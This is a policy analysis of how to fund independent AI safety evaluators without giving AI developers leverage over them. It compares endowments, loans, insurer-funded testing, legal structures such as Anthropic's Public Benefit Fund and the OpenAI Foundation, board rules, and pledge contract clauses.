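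Shares in an evaluator could in principle pay for an endowment if a foundation bought them and donated the gains. If a foundation had owned 2% of Goodfire when OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, a sale at that price would have brought in at least $100 million, enough for $4 million of evaluations a year at a 4% payout rate. But the sale would also have given one of the companies being assessed ownership of the evaluator. A foundation that wanted to avoid this would have to give up its best chance of a large gain, or insist from the start that the evaluator never sell itself to a developer.

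Halcyon Futures both makes grants and invests in companies. Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures* quotes its founder, Mike McCormick, a former partner at a venture capital firm, describing it as "a nonprofit and VC firm" that helped founders launch more than 20 organisations in two years and raise over $300 million from others. According to the grant directory Granted AI, Halcyon provides seed funding and serves on boards, and its venture fund has invested in at least 13 companies. McCormick said on The Delphi Podcast that the nonprofit came first and the fund second.

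The $300 million is Halcyon's own figure for money that other people supplied, so it is a poor guide to how much Halcyon itself could put into an endowment. Halcyon might recover the money it invests in shares, but not the money it gives as grants. Combining grants and investments also creates a conflict of interest, because Halcyon gave money to AVERI, which is working on standards for AI audits, and companies in Halcyon's portfolio could one day sell services that those standards require. AVERI could reduce this conflict by publishing its drafts and disclosing who asked for which changes.

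### Loans, recoverable grants and guarantees

American foundations can lend money for charitable work on easier terms than a bank would offer. Under tax law, these loans are program-related investments, a category that also includes some share purchases and guarantees. The main purpose must be charitable, and making a profit must not be a significant purpose. The foundation can count the money towards the roughly 5% of its assets that it must distribute each year. When the borrower repays the principal, the foundation must generally distribute that sum again.

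An evaluator that borrows has to make its payments even in a bad year. If it can't, the lender can agree to wait, write off part of the debt or claim any collateral. The risk of missed payments gives the lender a reason to want the evaluator to keep its paying customers, including any developer that dislikes a report. The loan agreement should therefore say that the lender can never demand early repayment because the evaluator lost a client or published an unwelcome finding.

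An evaluator repays a recoverable grant only if it does well financially. Suppose a foundation provides $2 million, and the evaluator owes 10% of any fee income above $5 million a year until it has returned the full sum. With $8 million in annual fees, it would pay $300,000 a year and finish in just under seven years. If its fees never passed $5 million a year, it would owe nothing, and the money would in effect be an ordinary grant. This protects the evaluator from debt, but it creates a conflict of interest because the foundation gets its money back sooner if the evaluator sells more. Tying repayment to income from customers other than developers would remove the worst of that conflict.

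A foundation can guarantee a bank's loan to an evaluator without putting up cash at the start. It promises to cover a share of the bank's loss, say 80%. If the evaluator fails while it owes $5 million and the bank recovers $1 million by selling its equipment, the foundation pays $3.2 million. If the evaluator repays the loan, the foundation pays nothing and the bank keeps the repayments. A guarantee can make borrowing cheaper, but it never produces capital for an endowment. It also gives the foundation the same interest as the bank in keeping the evaluator's customers happy.

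### A $10 million loan for secure computing

An evaluator may need its own well-protected computers before a developer will trust it with sensitive models or data. This kind of funder is already interested in secure computing. The mentor profile *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*, from the research training programme MATS, lists "hyper-secure AI compute" among Halcyon's project areas.

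Suppose a foundation lends an evaluator $10 million for such computers at 2% interest, with ten equal payments at the end of each year. Each payment is

$10 million × 0.02 ÷ (1 − 1.02⁻¹⁰) ≈ $1.11 million

At a commercial rate of 8%, the evaluator would pay $1.49 million a year. The foundation's loan saves it about $377,000 a year, so the loan is worth as much as a gift of roughly $2.5 million today. The foundation then passes every payment to a separate endowment that earns 5% a year and spends nothing until the tenth year.

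| What happens | Endowment after ten years | Yearly budget at a 4% payout rate |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator makes all ten payments | $14.0 million | $560,000 |
| It closes after the fifth payment, and its computers sell for $1 million | $9.1 million | $365,000 |
| It closes in the first year without paying, and its computers sell for $4 million | $6.2 million | $248,000 |
| The foundation skips the loan and gives the endowment $10 million at the start | $16.3 million | $652,000 |

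The loan looks good compared with a direct gift, because it buys the computers and still leaves the endowment most of what the gift would have produced. But $560,000 is a small budget. At 2.5% annual inflation, it would be worth about $440,000 in today's money, slightly less than AVERI plans to spend on one staff member for a year.

The evaluator also has to find $1.11 million every year. If developers pay it as fees for testing their models on the computers, the endowment's capital comes from direct fees. If donors provide it, they are funding the endowment indirectly and could just as well give to it directly. The loan is most useful when the money comes from a third kind of customer, such as a bank that wants to test an AI system on confidential records before using it.

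The evaluator might also need to replace most of its chips after five payments, when it would still owe $5.2 million. A five-year loan would match the equipment's useful life better but would nearly double the yearly payment, to $2.12 million. With either loan, the endowment's trustees would be waiting for money from one evaluator. If they also chose which evaluators to pay, they would have a reason to give work to that one. The foundation could prevent this by promising the endowment a fixed sum and bearing the risk of default itself.

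### Pledges of investment gains

Investors can also promise part of their profits to an evaluation fund. An investor who pledges 20% of any gain, puts $10 million into AI companies and sells for $60 million would owe the fund $10 million. At a 4% payout rate, that would provide $400,000 a year. The fund gets no money until the investor sells, and none at all if the investment loses money.

The conflict of interest depends on which shares the investor holds. Pledged gains from shares in a developer create the same conflict as the Anthropic co-founders' pledges, because a damaging report could reduce what the fund receives. If the shares are in an evaluator, the fund gains when that evaluator grows quickly or sells itself. Pledging gains from companies unrelated to AI would avoid both problems, though investors who care about AI safety often hold AI shares.

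None of these current cases is an investor-funded endowment for AI evaluation. AIUC and Vals AI raised money to build companies, and Halcyon makes grants and buys stakes. The developers' AI Safety Fund is closer in purpose, but the Frontier Model Forum names no investment firm among its supporters.

### Why an insurer might want accurate results

Unlike other investors, insurers can lose money whether a test is too lenient or too strict, which gives them a reason to pay for accurate evaluation. Suppose an AI agent has a 3% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss that a policy covers. The expected cost is $300,000 a year. If a lenient test led the insurer to put the chance at 1%, it would charge too little and lose $200,000 a year on average. If an overly strict test led it to put the chance at 6%, it would charge about $600,000, and a rival with a better test could take the customer.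 A developer that pays for its own test would usually object only if the test were too strict.

In Kahn's report on AVERI's launch, Miles Brundage said that insurers could require audits before covering businesses that depend on AI, or before covering OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He said AIUC donated because it saw auditing as a valuable way to check compliance with the standards it writes. The gift therefore supports work that could also bring AIUC business. AVERI doesn't conduct audits itself, so AIUC wasn't paying for a particular finding.

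AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls for AI agents. *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (AIUC, February 2026) announced the first insurance policy for AI voice agents based on the standard. ElevenLabs, which makes the agents, had put them through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, and insurers used the results to judge the risk. The policy can cover a case in which an agent gives a customer wrong information. The source is AIUC's own press release, but it shows an insurer relying on test results to cover an AI product.

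In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser describes the certification's conflicts of interest. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. It also accredits the auditors, starting with Schellman. The company seeking certification decides which agent to submit and chooses its auditor, who collects the other evidence. Zeltser compares this to bond issuers paying for their own credit ratings.

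AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. But AIUC apparently doesn't pay the claims, which weakens this answer. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, cites media reports that AIUC has no insurance licence. A licensed partner, such as Beazley, reportedly issues the policy and pays claims, while AIUC earns a commission. *What if AI goes rogue?* (The Star, 2025) also reported that AIUC works with large insurers to provide the policies.

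In the short run, AIUC earns more by certifying more agents. Bad certificates would still hurt it, because its partners could leave and contracts of this kind often reduce the commission when claims are high. But the insurer that pays the claims has a stronger reason to want accurate results, so it should choose the tester.

### Crash tests that insurers pay for

Kvist defends independent testing with a comparison to cars: "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing." Carmakers do crash-test their own cars, but American buyers can also consult the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded entirely by car insurers and their associations, according to IIHS's *Member groups*.

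The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is funded much like a pooled fund with a fixed budget. According to IIHS's *Membership*, each insurer pays a share of the yearly budget equal to its share of the members' liability premiums. New members start at 20% of the full amount and reach 100% in the fifth year, subject to a minimum. More than 100 insurers belong, and together they write 94% of American private car liability premiums.

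Membership is voluntary, and an insurer that left could still read the ratings for free, but few seem to leave. One reason may be that members get detailed loss data and software that identifies a vehicle's exact model and features. Private benefits like these can keep members in a voluntary fund.

The insurers that fund IIHS also have a say in running it. State Farm's *Auto safety* notes that the company helped found IIHS in the 1950s and still sits on the board of its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute. An AI developer on its evaluator's board would have a serious conflict of interest. The insurers' role is less of a problem because they don't make the cars, but they can still steer the research towards their own costs. IIHS spent years testing bumper damage in low-speed crashes, which affects repair bills more than deaths.

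IIHS can also buy a car from a dealer and crash it without the manufacturer's permission. An AI evaluator can test a model without the developer's permission only if the model is already public, and even then it may see only the answers and not the model itself.

IIHS began publishing crash ratings in 1995. IIHS's *Who we are* reports that about half of vehicles were at first rated marginal or poor, the two lowest ratings, in its original frontal test, and that virtually all have been rated good since the 2013 model year. Automakers may have achieved part of this improvement by designing cars for that particular test. When IIHS introduced a frontal test that struck a smaller part of the car, most vehicles again did badly at first. IIHS has kept adding harder tests, and AI evaluators have to do the same when models master old benchmarks.

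Claims data give a better check because a carmaker can't prepare for them in the same way. The Highway Loss Data Institute found that cars with electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, had 15% to 17% lower collision losses. More manufacturers then added it, and the federal government now requires it on new passenger vehicles. These accounts, which come from the organisations themselves, show that insurers paid for demanding tests for decades and that carmakers changed their designs in response. They don't show how many lives the ratings saved, because seat-belt laws, federal rules and better roads also made driving safer.

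### What AI insurers lack

The Highway Loss Data Institute has auto insurance claims going back to 1981 from companies that write about 85% of the market. Standard vehicle identification numbers let it tie each claim to an exact model. AI has nothing comparable. In its *Response to Consultation*, AIUC asked the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, for a common way to classify AI incidents and near misses. Without one, two insurers could record the same failure differently and be unable to combine their data.

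An AI product can also change after a test. AIUC lists changes that should trigger a new assessment, including a different model version, new instructions, new tools and wider permissions. It told the board that testing the underlying model alone can't establish whether a particular use of it is properly controlled. That is a fair point about a bank's customer-service agent, but it also means insurers may want a quite different evaluation from one that checks whether a developer's unreleased model can deceive its supervisors.

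Insurers can cover millions of drivers because most crashes are unrelated, but one flaw in a widely used AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies on the same day. AIUC asked the board to encourage monitoring of companies' shared dependence on the same models. An insurer that can't estimate this risk may exclude AI from its policies, and then it has no reason to pay for evaluations.

Even an insurer that covers AI cares only about the losses it would have to pay. Neely repeats the claim that a $20 coding agent could do $200 million of damage. With a policy limit of $10 million, the insurer would bear 5% of that. Levine (2025) pointed out in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that if AI wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to sue. Insurers therefore have little reason to fund tests for the disasters that worry many evaluators most, so donors or governments would still have to pay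 for those tests.

The market is also small and young. Nearly every American state requires drivers to have liability insurance, while AI companies can mostly choose whether to buy cover. New firms are still entering, such as Harbor, which Daniel Elechiguerra and three Stanford classmates are building (Sellers 2026, *The risk-averse skydiver building insurance for AI agents*). Kvist, who sells insurance for AI agents, predicted in 2025 that it would be a $500 billion market by 2030. If premiums reached a thousandth of that, $500 million a year, and insurers gave 1% of them to a common testing body, it would have $5 million a year.

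## Legal forms and control of the fund

A fund's legal form determines who owns the money once developers, donors or insurers have handed it over, who can later change what it is for, and who can sue if the owner misuses it. Under American law, a fund for AI evaluation could take several forms, some of which leave the payer in control.

### Six forms compared

The labels overlap because some describe an organisation's legal form and others describe how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) taxes it. For example, a charitable trust with one wealthy donor normally counts as a private foundation for tax purposes.

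| Form | Who owns the assets | Who can change the purpose | Who can sue to enforce it | Main federal tax and payout rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable trust | The trustees, for the stated purpose | A court, on limited grounds | The state attorney general, a co-trustee and, in many states, the donor | Usually those of a private foundation |
| Non-charitable purpose trust | The trustees, for the stated purpose | Whoever the trust document names, or a court | An enforcer whom the document names or a court appoints | No tax exemption and no required payout |
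| Private foundation | The foundation | Its board, within charity law and the terms of past gifts | The state attorney general, or a director | 1.39% tax on investment income; yearly payout of about 5% of assets |
| Public charity | The charity | Its board, within the same limits | The state attorney general, or a director | Usually no tax on investment income and no required payout, but it must show broad support |
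| Donor-advised fund | The charity that runs the account | That charity | The state attorney general, but rarely the donor | No required payout from the account |
| Company-owned subsidiary | The subsidiary, which the company owns | The company | The company's stockholders, indirectly | Usually taxed as part of the company; no required payout |

A charitable trust gives its managers the least freedom. If the trustees decide that evaluating AI is a waste of money and want to spend the capital on malaria nets instead, they have to persuade a court that the original purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. The court will usually then choose a similar purpose. This protects evaluators from trustees who lose interest or give in to pressure. But the founders should word the purpose broadly, since a trust "for testing large language models" might be out of date within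 a decade.

Enforcement is weaker. Members of the public normally can't sue over a charitable trust, even though it exists for their benefit. The state attorney general acts for them, but usually has a small charities department and many other priorities. Many states also let the donor sue, which is awkward if the donor is an AI developer.

The fund's purpose also affects its tax status. The US tax code exempts organisations that do "testing for public safety", but donors can't deduct gifts to an organisation that does only that. A fund would do better to describe its work as scientific research and to publish the results. Treasury rules don't count routine testing of commercial products as scientific research, so the IRS could challenge a fund that paid for confidential reports to developers.

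A non-charitable purpose trust avoids these restrictions. One example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's directors. It is a Delaware trust whose trustees manage it for a purpose rather than for beneficiaries, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). With no beneficiaries, nobody has an obvious reason to sue, so the trust document has to name someone who can sue to enforce the trust. Anthropic gave this right to itself and to large, long-standing stockholders. A trust that paid evaluators would need an enforcer with no stake in a developer, such as a university or a consumer organisation.

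The main drawback of a purpose trust is tax. A purpose trust earning $5 million of interest a year could owe about $2 million in federal tax, though it could reduce this by giving income to charities. A private foundation with the same income would owe about $70,000.

Private foundations accept strict rules in return for low taxes. With few exceptions, they can't do business with their major donors, and they can't keep a large stake in a company those donors control. Both rules are useful for an AI fund because they make it harder for a developer to donate shares and keep using the foundation as an ally.

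A public charity has fewer restrictions, but under the usual test at least a third of its support over five years must come from the public. Gifts from any one private donor count only up to 2% of total support, while government grants generally count in full. Suppose six developers each give a fund $15 million over five years and small donors give another $10 million. The total is $100 million, so each developer's gift counts as only $2 million. Public support is $22 million, or 22%, and the fund fails the test. If a government added $20 million, public support would rise to 37% and the fund would pass.

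Donors can avoid this problem by placing the money with an existing public charity. In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar, launched Humanity AI, a $500 million, five-year initiative to direct AI towards public benefit. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that manages money for other donors, oversees its pooled fund and was to hire its executive director, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). Humanity AI's five priorities are democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security, but a fund for evaluation could use the same arrangement. Such a fund would depend on its host charity, much as the developers' AI Safety Fund depended on the Meridian Institute until Meridian closed.

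The charity that runs a donor-advised fund can refuse a donor's recommendation, but it rarely has a reason to refuse a lawful gift to another charity. The donor can therefore stop recommending gifts to an evaluator as easily as it could stop funding the evaluator directly.

A lot of AI money may soon pass through such funds. Anthropic matches its employees' pledges of shares to charity, three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. It has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, and some of the shares may go into donor-advised funds. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

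### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, a month before its shares began trading, Anthropic announced a much larger fund and chose the legal form that leaves it with the most control. The company committed 5% of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic wrote that it preferred an LLC to a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between forms of giving. It ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

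Reports since then conflict on whether the fund has received its shares. UA.News, relaying a TechCrunch story, reports that it has received nearly 850 million. Pollard, writing for the Associated Press on 22 November, still described the 5% as something Anthropic "plans to dedicate". *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) put the commitment at about 847 million shares and reported that nobody had yet given away any of the promised money. The shares are probably committed, and possibly transferred, but no charity seems to have benefited from them. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, the shares were worth about $75 billion.

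Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline in October. UA.News now reports that it is $83, the price at which Anthropic first sold shares to the public, so the first increase would become possible at $124.50. The October wording is ambiguous about later increases. If each step is half of the original price, four increases would be possible by the time the share price tripled to $249, and the fund could own 13% of the company. If each step is 50% above the last one, only two would be possible, for a total of 9%. The company would be worth about $4.5 trillion at that price, so the difference would be $180 billion. Either way, the board can decline to add anything.

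The condition of stockholder approval sounds like an outside check, but it may not be much of one. Since the listing, a company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders has held 50.1% of the vote on general matters, as Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reported from the final prospectus. If the fund came to an ordinary vote, the co-founders could approve it by themselves. The fund's own shares don't help outsiders either. Faisal describes them as Class N, which normally carries no vote on general matters, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

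The people who control Anthropic can therefore control the fund. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, and the founders can decide the other three seats. The trust gives the fund some distance from ordinary investors who might want the shares back. But it is a check on Anthropic's board and was not designed to make an evaluation fund independent of Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

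Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* explains that under corporate law only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Delaware also lets stockholders of a public benefit corporation sue if directors fail to weigh its public purpose against profit. In a listed company, a group needs only $2 million of shares to bring such a case, or about 22,500 Anthropic shares. But judges give directors a lot of room when they weigh such interests, and ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) found that the company's filing leaves it "wiggle room". An evaluator that the fund had only promised to support would have no claim as a member of the public, so it would need a signed grant agreement.

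Anthropic may also have had tax reasons for choosing an LLC. If it gave 5% of its shares to a private foundation, the foundation would probably have to sell most of them within about five years, because the founders hold so many of the votes. The foundation would also have to pay out about 5% of its assets each year, or about $3.8 billion at the November price. The LLC can keep the shares for decades without donating anything.

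None of the purposes reported so far is independent evaluation. Anthropic's examples are large donations to nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whom AI displaces. It wrote that safety research with commercial value would stay inside the company. UA.News reports that the fund's first commitment is $200 million for studying AI's effect on workers, but Anthropic treats that money in its announcement as an earlier pledge by the company. The fund could donate to a nonprofit evaluator, but the money would then come from a subsidiary of a developer that the evaluator assesses, and METR's current policy would probably rule out such a donation.

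The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reported that Anthropic promised in October to publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months. Anthropic could still make the fund useful to evaluators by permanently giving part of it to an independent charity. Half of one percent of the fund, sold at the November price, would be about $377 million. At a 4% payout rate, this would provide $15 million a year, more than METR received in contributions in 2024. Anthropic would have to give up any right to take the money back or choose the charity's board.

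### The OpenAI Foundation

Anthropic owns its fund, whereas the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove OpenAI's directors. Besides its stake of about 26%, the foundation received a warrant in the restructuring of October 2025, which gives it a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI must honour the warrant if the foundation meets its terms, while Anthropic's board can refuse to enlarge Anthropic's fund.

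The attorneys general of Delaware and California also have a duty to protect the foundation's assets. They investigated the restructuring before it went ahead and obtained promises about safety and governance. Either office could act if the foundation's directors used its assets for private gain. No public official has the same duty to protect the assets of Anthropic's LLC.

OpenAI's nonprofit has filed its tax returns as a public charity. Unlike a private foundation, a public charity can normally keep a stake as large as the nonprofit's 26% of OpenAI, and it has no general duty to pay out 5% of its assets a year. The nonprofit could therefore hold its wealth for a long time and give away little. When OpenAI restructured, the nonprofit announced a $25 billion commitment, with no fixed timetable, to health and to "AI resilience", meaning technical ways to protect society from AI's risks. Safety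 evaluation could fit under AI resilience more easily than under any purpose Anthropic has named for its fund.

None of this makes the foundation independent of OpenAI. At the restructuring, nearly the same people sat on both boards, including Sam Altman. Delaware's attorney general asked that at least two of the foundation's directors be off the company's board within a year, including the chair of the safety committee, which hears disputes between Transluce and OpenAI. Two directors can object to a decision but can't outvote the rest.

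Altman has suggested a third kind of owner, a sovereign wealth fund. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he floated giving the US government a 5% stake in OpenAI through such a fund, which could distribute returns to Americans. The plan is preliminary and would probably need Congress to act. A public fund would take ownership away from the company, but an evaluator might not feel much safer, given how the White House has treated its own AI testing centre.

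### Rules for the fund's board

Developers can gain control of a charity's board even if none of them owns the charity. The founders of an evaluation fund would have to write rules against this into its governing documents, but a determined company could find ways around most of those rules.

Control of a fund depends most on who appoints its board. Donors often choose a charity's first board, and that board then chooses its successors, so the original donors' preferences can last for decades. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works partly this way. Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, but must give advance notice to the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is to sit on that committee. Advance notice gives a company time to argue against a candidate, but not the power to veto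 one.

An evaluation fund could instead let several outside institutions, such as a scientific academy, a consumer group and an association of insurers, fill one or two seats each. A developer could get around this by funding those institutions, so any institution that gets more than, say, 5% of its income from developers would have to lose its seats.

Even well-chosen board members have to keep the body that appointed them happy if it can also dismiss them at will. A fund should allow removal only for listed reasons, such as fraud or an undisclosed conflict, and only by a court or a large majority of the other members. A hostile majority could still add new seats and fill them with allies, so the founding document should fix the size of the board.

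Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms that their colleagues can renew without limit, so a trustee who displeases the others can lose their seat within a year. Non-renewable six-year terms would give members less reason to please anyone. On a board of nine with three seats open every two years, someone who gained control of all appointments would need two rounds to get a majority, whereas with one-year terms they could replace the whole board within a year.

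Vacancies can do the same damage less visibly. Zinner reports that one of the trust's five seats was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. One vacancy isn't suspicious, but several can shift control of a fund. If a fund has seven independent members and two from industry, and four of the independent members leave and nobody replaces them, the two industry members need only one ally to win a vote. A quorum of six would prevent this, as would a rule that a court fills any seat left empty for more than 90 days.

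A ban on shareholdings is hard to enforce. A member can transfer shares to a spouse, hold them through a private fund, or sell them while expecting a job at the same company next year. The ban should therefore cover close family and private funds, and continue for two years after the member leaves. It can't sensibly cover ordinary index funds, because almost anyone with an American pension owns some Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. The fund itself should sell any shares that a developer gives it.

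There is a case for giving developers a minority of board seats because they know things outsiders don't, such as which tests are technically possible. On a board of nine that decides by simple majority, two industry members need three allies to block a grant. If a grant requires six votes, they need only two allies. A high enough voting threshold can therefore give a minority a veto. The fund could get the same knowledge from a separate technical panel with no votes, although panel members who see draft decisions could still warn developers about them.

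Published minutes let outsiders check whether the board follows its other rules, but the requirement to publish them is also the easiest rule to get around, because members can settle a matter by telephone and record only that they "discussed" it. The fund would do better to publish each vote, the reasons for each grant or refusal, and a log of every contact between board members and payers. It could withhold details of security flaws for a fixed period. Even a full record of the board's decisions won't show which evaluators never applied because they expected a refusal.

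### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American nonprofit research corporation, has worked under similar conditions since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the makers of cars and engines set it up because they kept fighting over research into the health effects of exhaust fumes, and each side distrusted studies that the other had paid for. HEI typically gets half of its core funding from the EPA and half from industry. Its first chair was Archibald Cox, the prosecutor whom President Nixon had ordered dismissed for investigating Watergate.

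HEI uses two committees to separate its payers from the science. A research committee selects and oversees studies. When a study is finished, a review committee that had no part in choosing it assesses the results, and HEI publishes the committee's commentary with the study. The payers can comment on HEI's research plans, but they don't select the scientists or approve the findings. HEI publishes results even if a payer dislikes them.

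HEI's best-known test came in the late 1990s, when the EPA justified stricter limits on fine particles in the air with two large American studies that had linked them to earlier deaths. Industry groups attacked the studies and demanded the data, which the researchers had promised to keep confidential. HEI commissioned a separate team to check and reanalyse the data, and in 2000 it reported results close to the original ones, which was bad news for the companies that paid half of its budget. A few years later, HEI published a correction that was unwelcome to supporters of stricter limits. Researchers on an HEI-funded study of American cities had found that a software setting distorted their results, and the corrected estimates of the short-term effect on deaths were about half as large.

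These two episodes are better evidence of HEI's independence than any rule in its documents, because HEI disappointed a major funder each time and survived. But there are only two of them, and it is easier to keep funders out of a reanalysis of data than out of decisions about what to study. If neither the agency nor the carmakers wanted research on a question, HEI would have had little reason to take it up.

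HEI's balance also depends on its two funders having different interests. Evidence that exhaust was harmful would strengthen the EPA's case for regulation and raise the carmakers' costs, so each had a reason to watch the other. An AI fund paid for half by the federal government and half by developers would not have the same protection in 2026. The White House has favoured voluntary commitments over regulation, and officials told the government's testing centre to stop publishing its assessments. If both funders preferred that findings go unpublished, splitting the funding between them would not protect the fund. Insurers, or companies that buy AI systems, would be better counterweights to the developers because mistakes cost them money.

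### The Youth AI Safety Institute

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit best known for rating films and games for parents, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in 2026 to test AI products that children and teenagers use. The institute started with a yearly budget of $20 million. Duffy reports in *Child safety lab launching 'independent crash testing' for AI tools* that its backers include the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic, Pinterest, the Walton Family Foundation and the Goldman Sachs banker Gene Sykes. Common Sense told her that the funders would have no say in the institute's operation or research.

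If the institute keeps this promise, no funder can choose a test or edit a result, but any funder can still decline to renew its support. Anthropic funds the institute, as does OpenAI through its foundation, and both companies make products that the institute has a reason to test. At a 4% payout rate, the institute would need a $500 million endowment to cover its yearly budget.

The institute's advisers include Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who studies children's use of technology; Mehran Sahami, a Stanford computer scientist; and John Giannandrea, who used to run Apple's AI strategy. Common Sense recruited them, and Duffy says their task is to oversee the institute. But an advisory board normally can't hire the director, approve the budget or overrule the parent organisation, so its members can do little more than resign if a funder interferes. Former technology executives often keep shares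 in the companies they worked for, so the institute should publish what its advisers own.

Common Sense has dealings with one funder, OpenAI. The two announced a partnership in 2024, and in January 2026 they agreed to back a joint California ballot measure on children's safety with AI. An organisation may have good reasons to work with a company on legislation, but it then has something to lose if its institute rates that company very badly. A separately incorporated institute with its own board would be better protected, provided Common Sense couldn't appoint and dismiss that board at will.

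Outsiders have one way to check the promise. Before the institute existed, Common Sense rated ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok on a scale from "minimal risk" to "unacceptable". If the institute tests later versions and publishes its methods, researchers can see whether products linked to its funders start to get better ratings than Meta AI and Grok. They would have to repeat the old tests on the new versions, because a better rating might only mean that a company has made its product safer.

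## Making promises to pay last

An evaluation fund with a well-protected board will still have to close if its contributors stop paying. How easily they can stop depends on the kind of promise they made.

### Six kinds of commitment

The table starts with the promises that are easiest to withdraw. In escrow, a neutral agent holds the money and releases it when the recipient meets agreed conditions.

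| Commitment | After a bad evaluation | After a fall in revenue | After a takeover | After a change of management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The payer can drop or reword it | The payer can drop it | The buyer can ignore it | New managers can ignore it |
| Yearly budget line | The payer can cut it next year | The payer can cut it at once | The buyer writes its own budget | New managers write their own budget |
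| Signed multi-year contract | The payer can look for a broken condition, or refuse to pay and risk a lawsuit | It can ask for easier terms, or escape most of the debt in bankruptcy | The company still owes the money, but a buyer of its assets alone may not | The company still owes the money |
| Money in escrow | The payer can dispute the release | It can miss later deposits | The buyer can dispute the release | New managers can dispute the release |
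| Irrevocable transfer | The payer can only decline to give again | Creditors may recover a gift that the payer made while insolvent | The buyer can't take the money back | New managers can't take the money back |
| Statutory duty | The payer can lobby for repeal or go to court | It may owe less, if the formula follows revenue | The buyer has to pay, if the law covers it | The company still has to pay |

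For an evaluator, Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is currently closer to a budget line than to an irrevocable transfer, because Anthropic still owns it.

Unlike weaker promises, a contract creates a debt that the company still owes when its managers change. American states differ on whether a charity can enforce a pledge if the charity gave nothing in return, so the agreement should record what the fund promises in exchange, such as publishing its evaluations. Escrow is safer, but only if the conditions for release are precise. If the agent may release money only after "satisfactory performance", a displeased company can dispute whether the fund's performance was satisfactory.

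An irrevocable transfer protects money the company has already paid, while a statutory duty to pay can bring in money every year as long as the law lasts. A fund would ideally have both, since legislators can repeal the duty but can't easily take back an endowment that a charity already owns.

### The clauses that matter

Payments should be due on fixed calendar dates. A company that pays "after the annual review" can read the year's findings before it decides whether to pay.

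Every condition in the contract gives the payer a lawful reason to stop paying, so there should be few of them, and an arbitrator should decide whether the fund has broken one. A company can reasonably require the fund to keep its charitable status and publish audited accounts. A condition that the fund maintain "a constructive relationship" with the company would let the company stop paying because of a harsh report.

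Many commercial contracts let either side terminate "for convenience", meaning without giving a reason. A pledge to an evaluation fund should allow termination only if a court or arbitrator finds serious misuse of the money. If a company insists on a way out, the contract can require two years' notice, with payments continuing until the notice period ends.

Interest on late payments is a weak deterrent. The American audit regulator charges 6% a year on overdue fees. At that rate, a company that paid $20 million one year late would owe an extra $1.2 million. An acceleration clause is stronger, because it makes every remaining payment due at once if the company misses one. It is also legally safer than a huge fine, since American courts often refuse to enforce penalties out of proportion to the loss.

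The hardest clause to write concerns successors. A buyer of a company's shares gets a company that still has its debts, but a buyer of only its models and chips may be able to avoid them. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI startup Inflection and licensed its models without buying the company, so Inflection kept its own obligations. A pledge should therefore forbid the developer to sell or license its main assets unless the buyer first takes over the pledge in writing. American states used such clauses against tobacco companies. The *Smokeless Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement* (National Association of Attorneys General, 2020) has separate clauses on brand transfers, bankruptcy, notice of material transfers and successors.

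### A developer that leaves in year two

Suppose a developer pledges $20 million a year for five years to a fund that spends $20 million a year and has no other income. Halfway through the second year, after a damaging report, the developer announces that it will pay nothing more. The table compares three payment schedules, ignoring interest and inflation.

| | One payment each year | Three years' money at signing, the rest in years four and five | Three years' money at signing, the rest in years two and three |
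|---|---|---|---|
| Paid before the developer leaves | $40 million | $60 million | $80 million |
| Still in the fund | $10 million | $30 million | $50 million |
| Evaluators can work until | End of year two | End of year three | End of year four |
| Unpaid part of the pledge | $60 million | $40 million | $20 million |

With yearly payments, the fund has six months to find another contributor. If it receives three years' money at signing, it has 18 months. Under the last schedule, it has two and a half years, because each new payment covers a year still far off.

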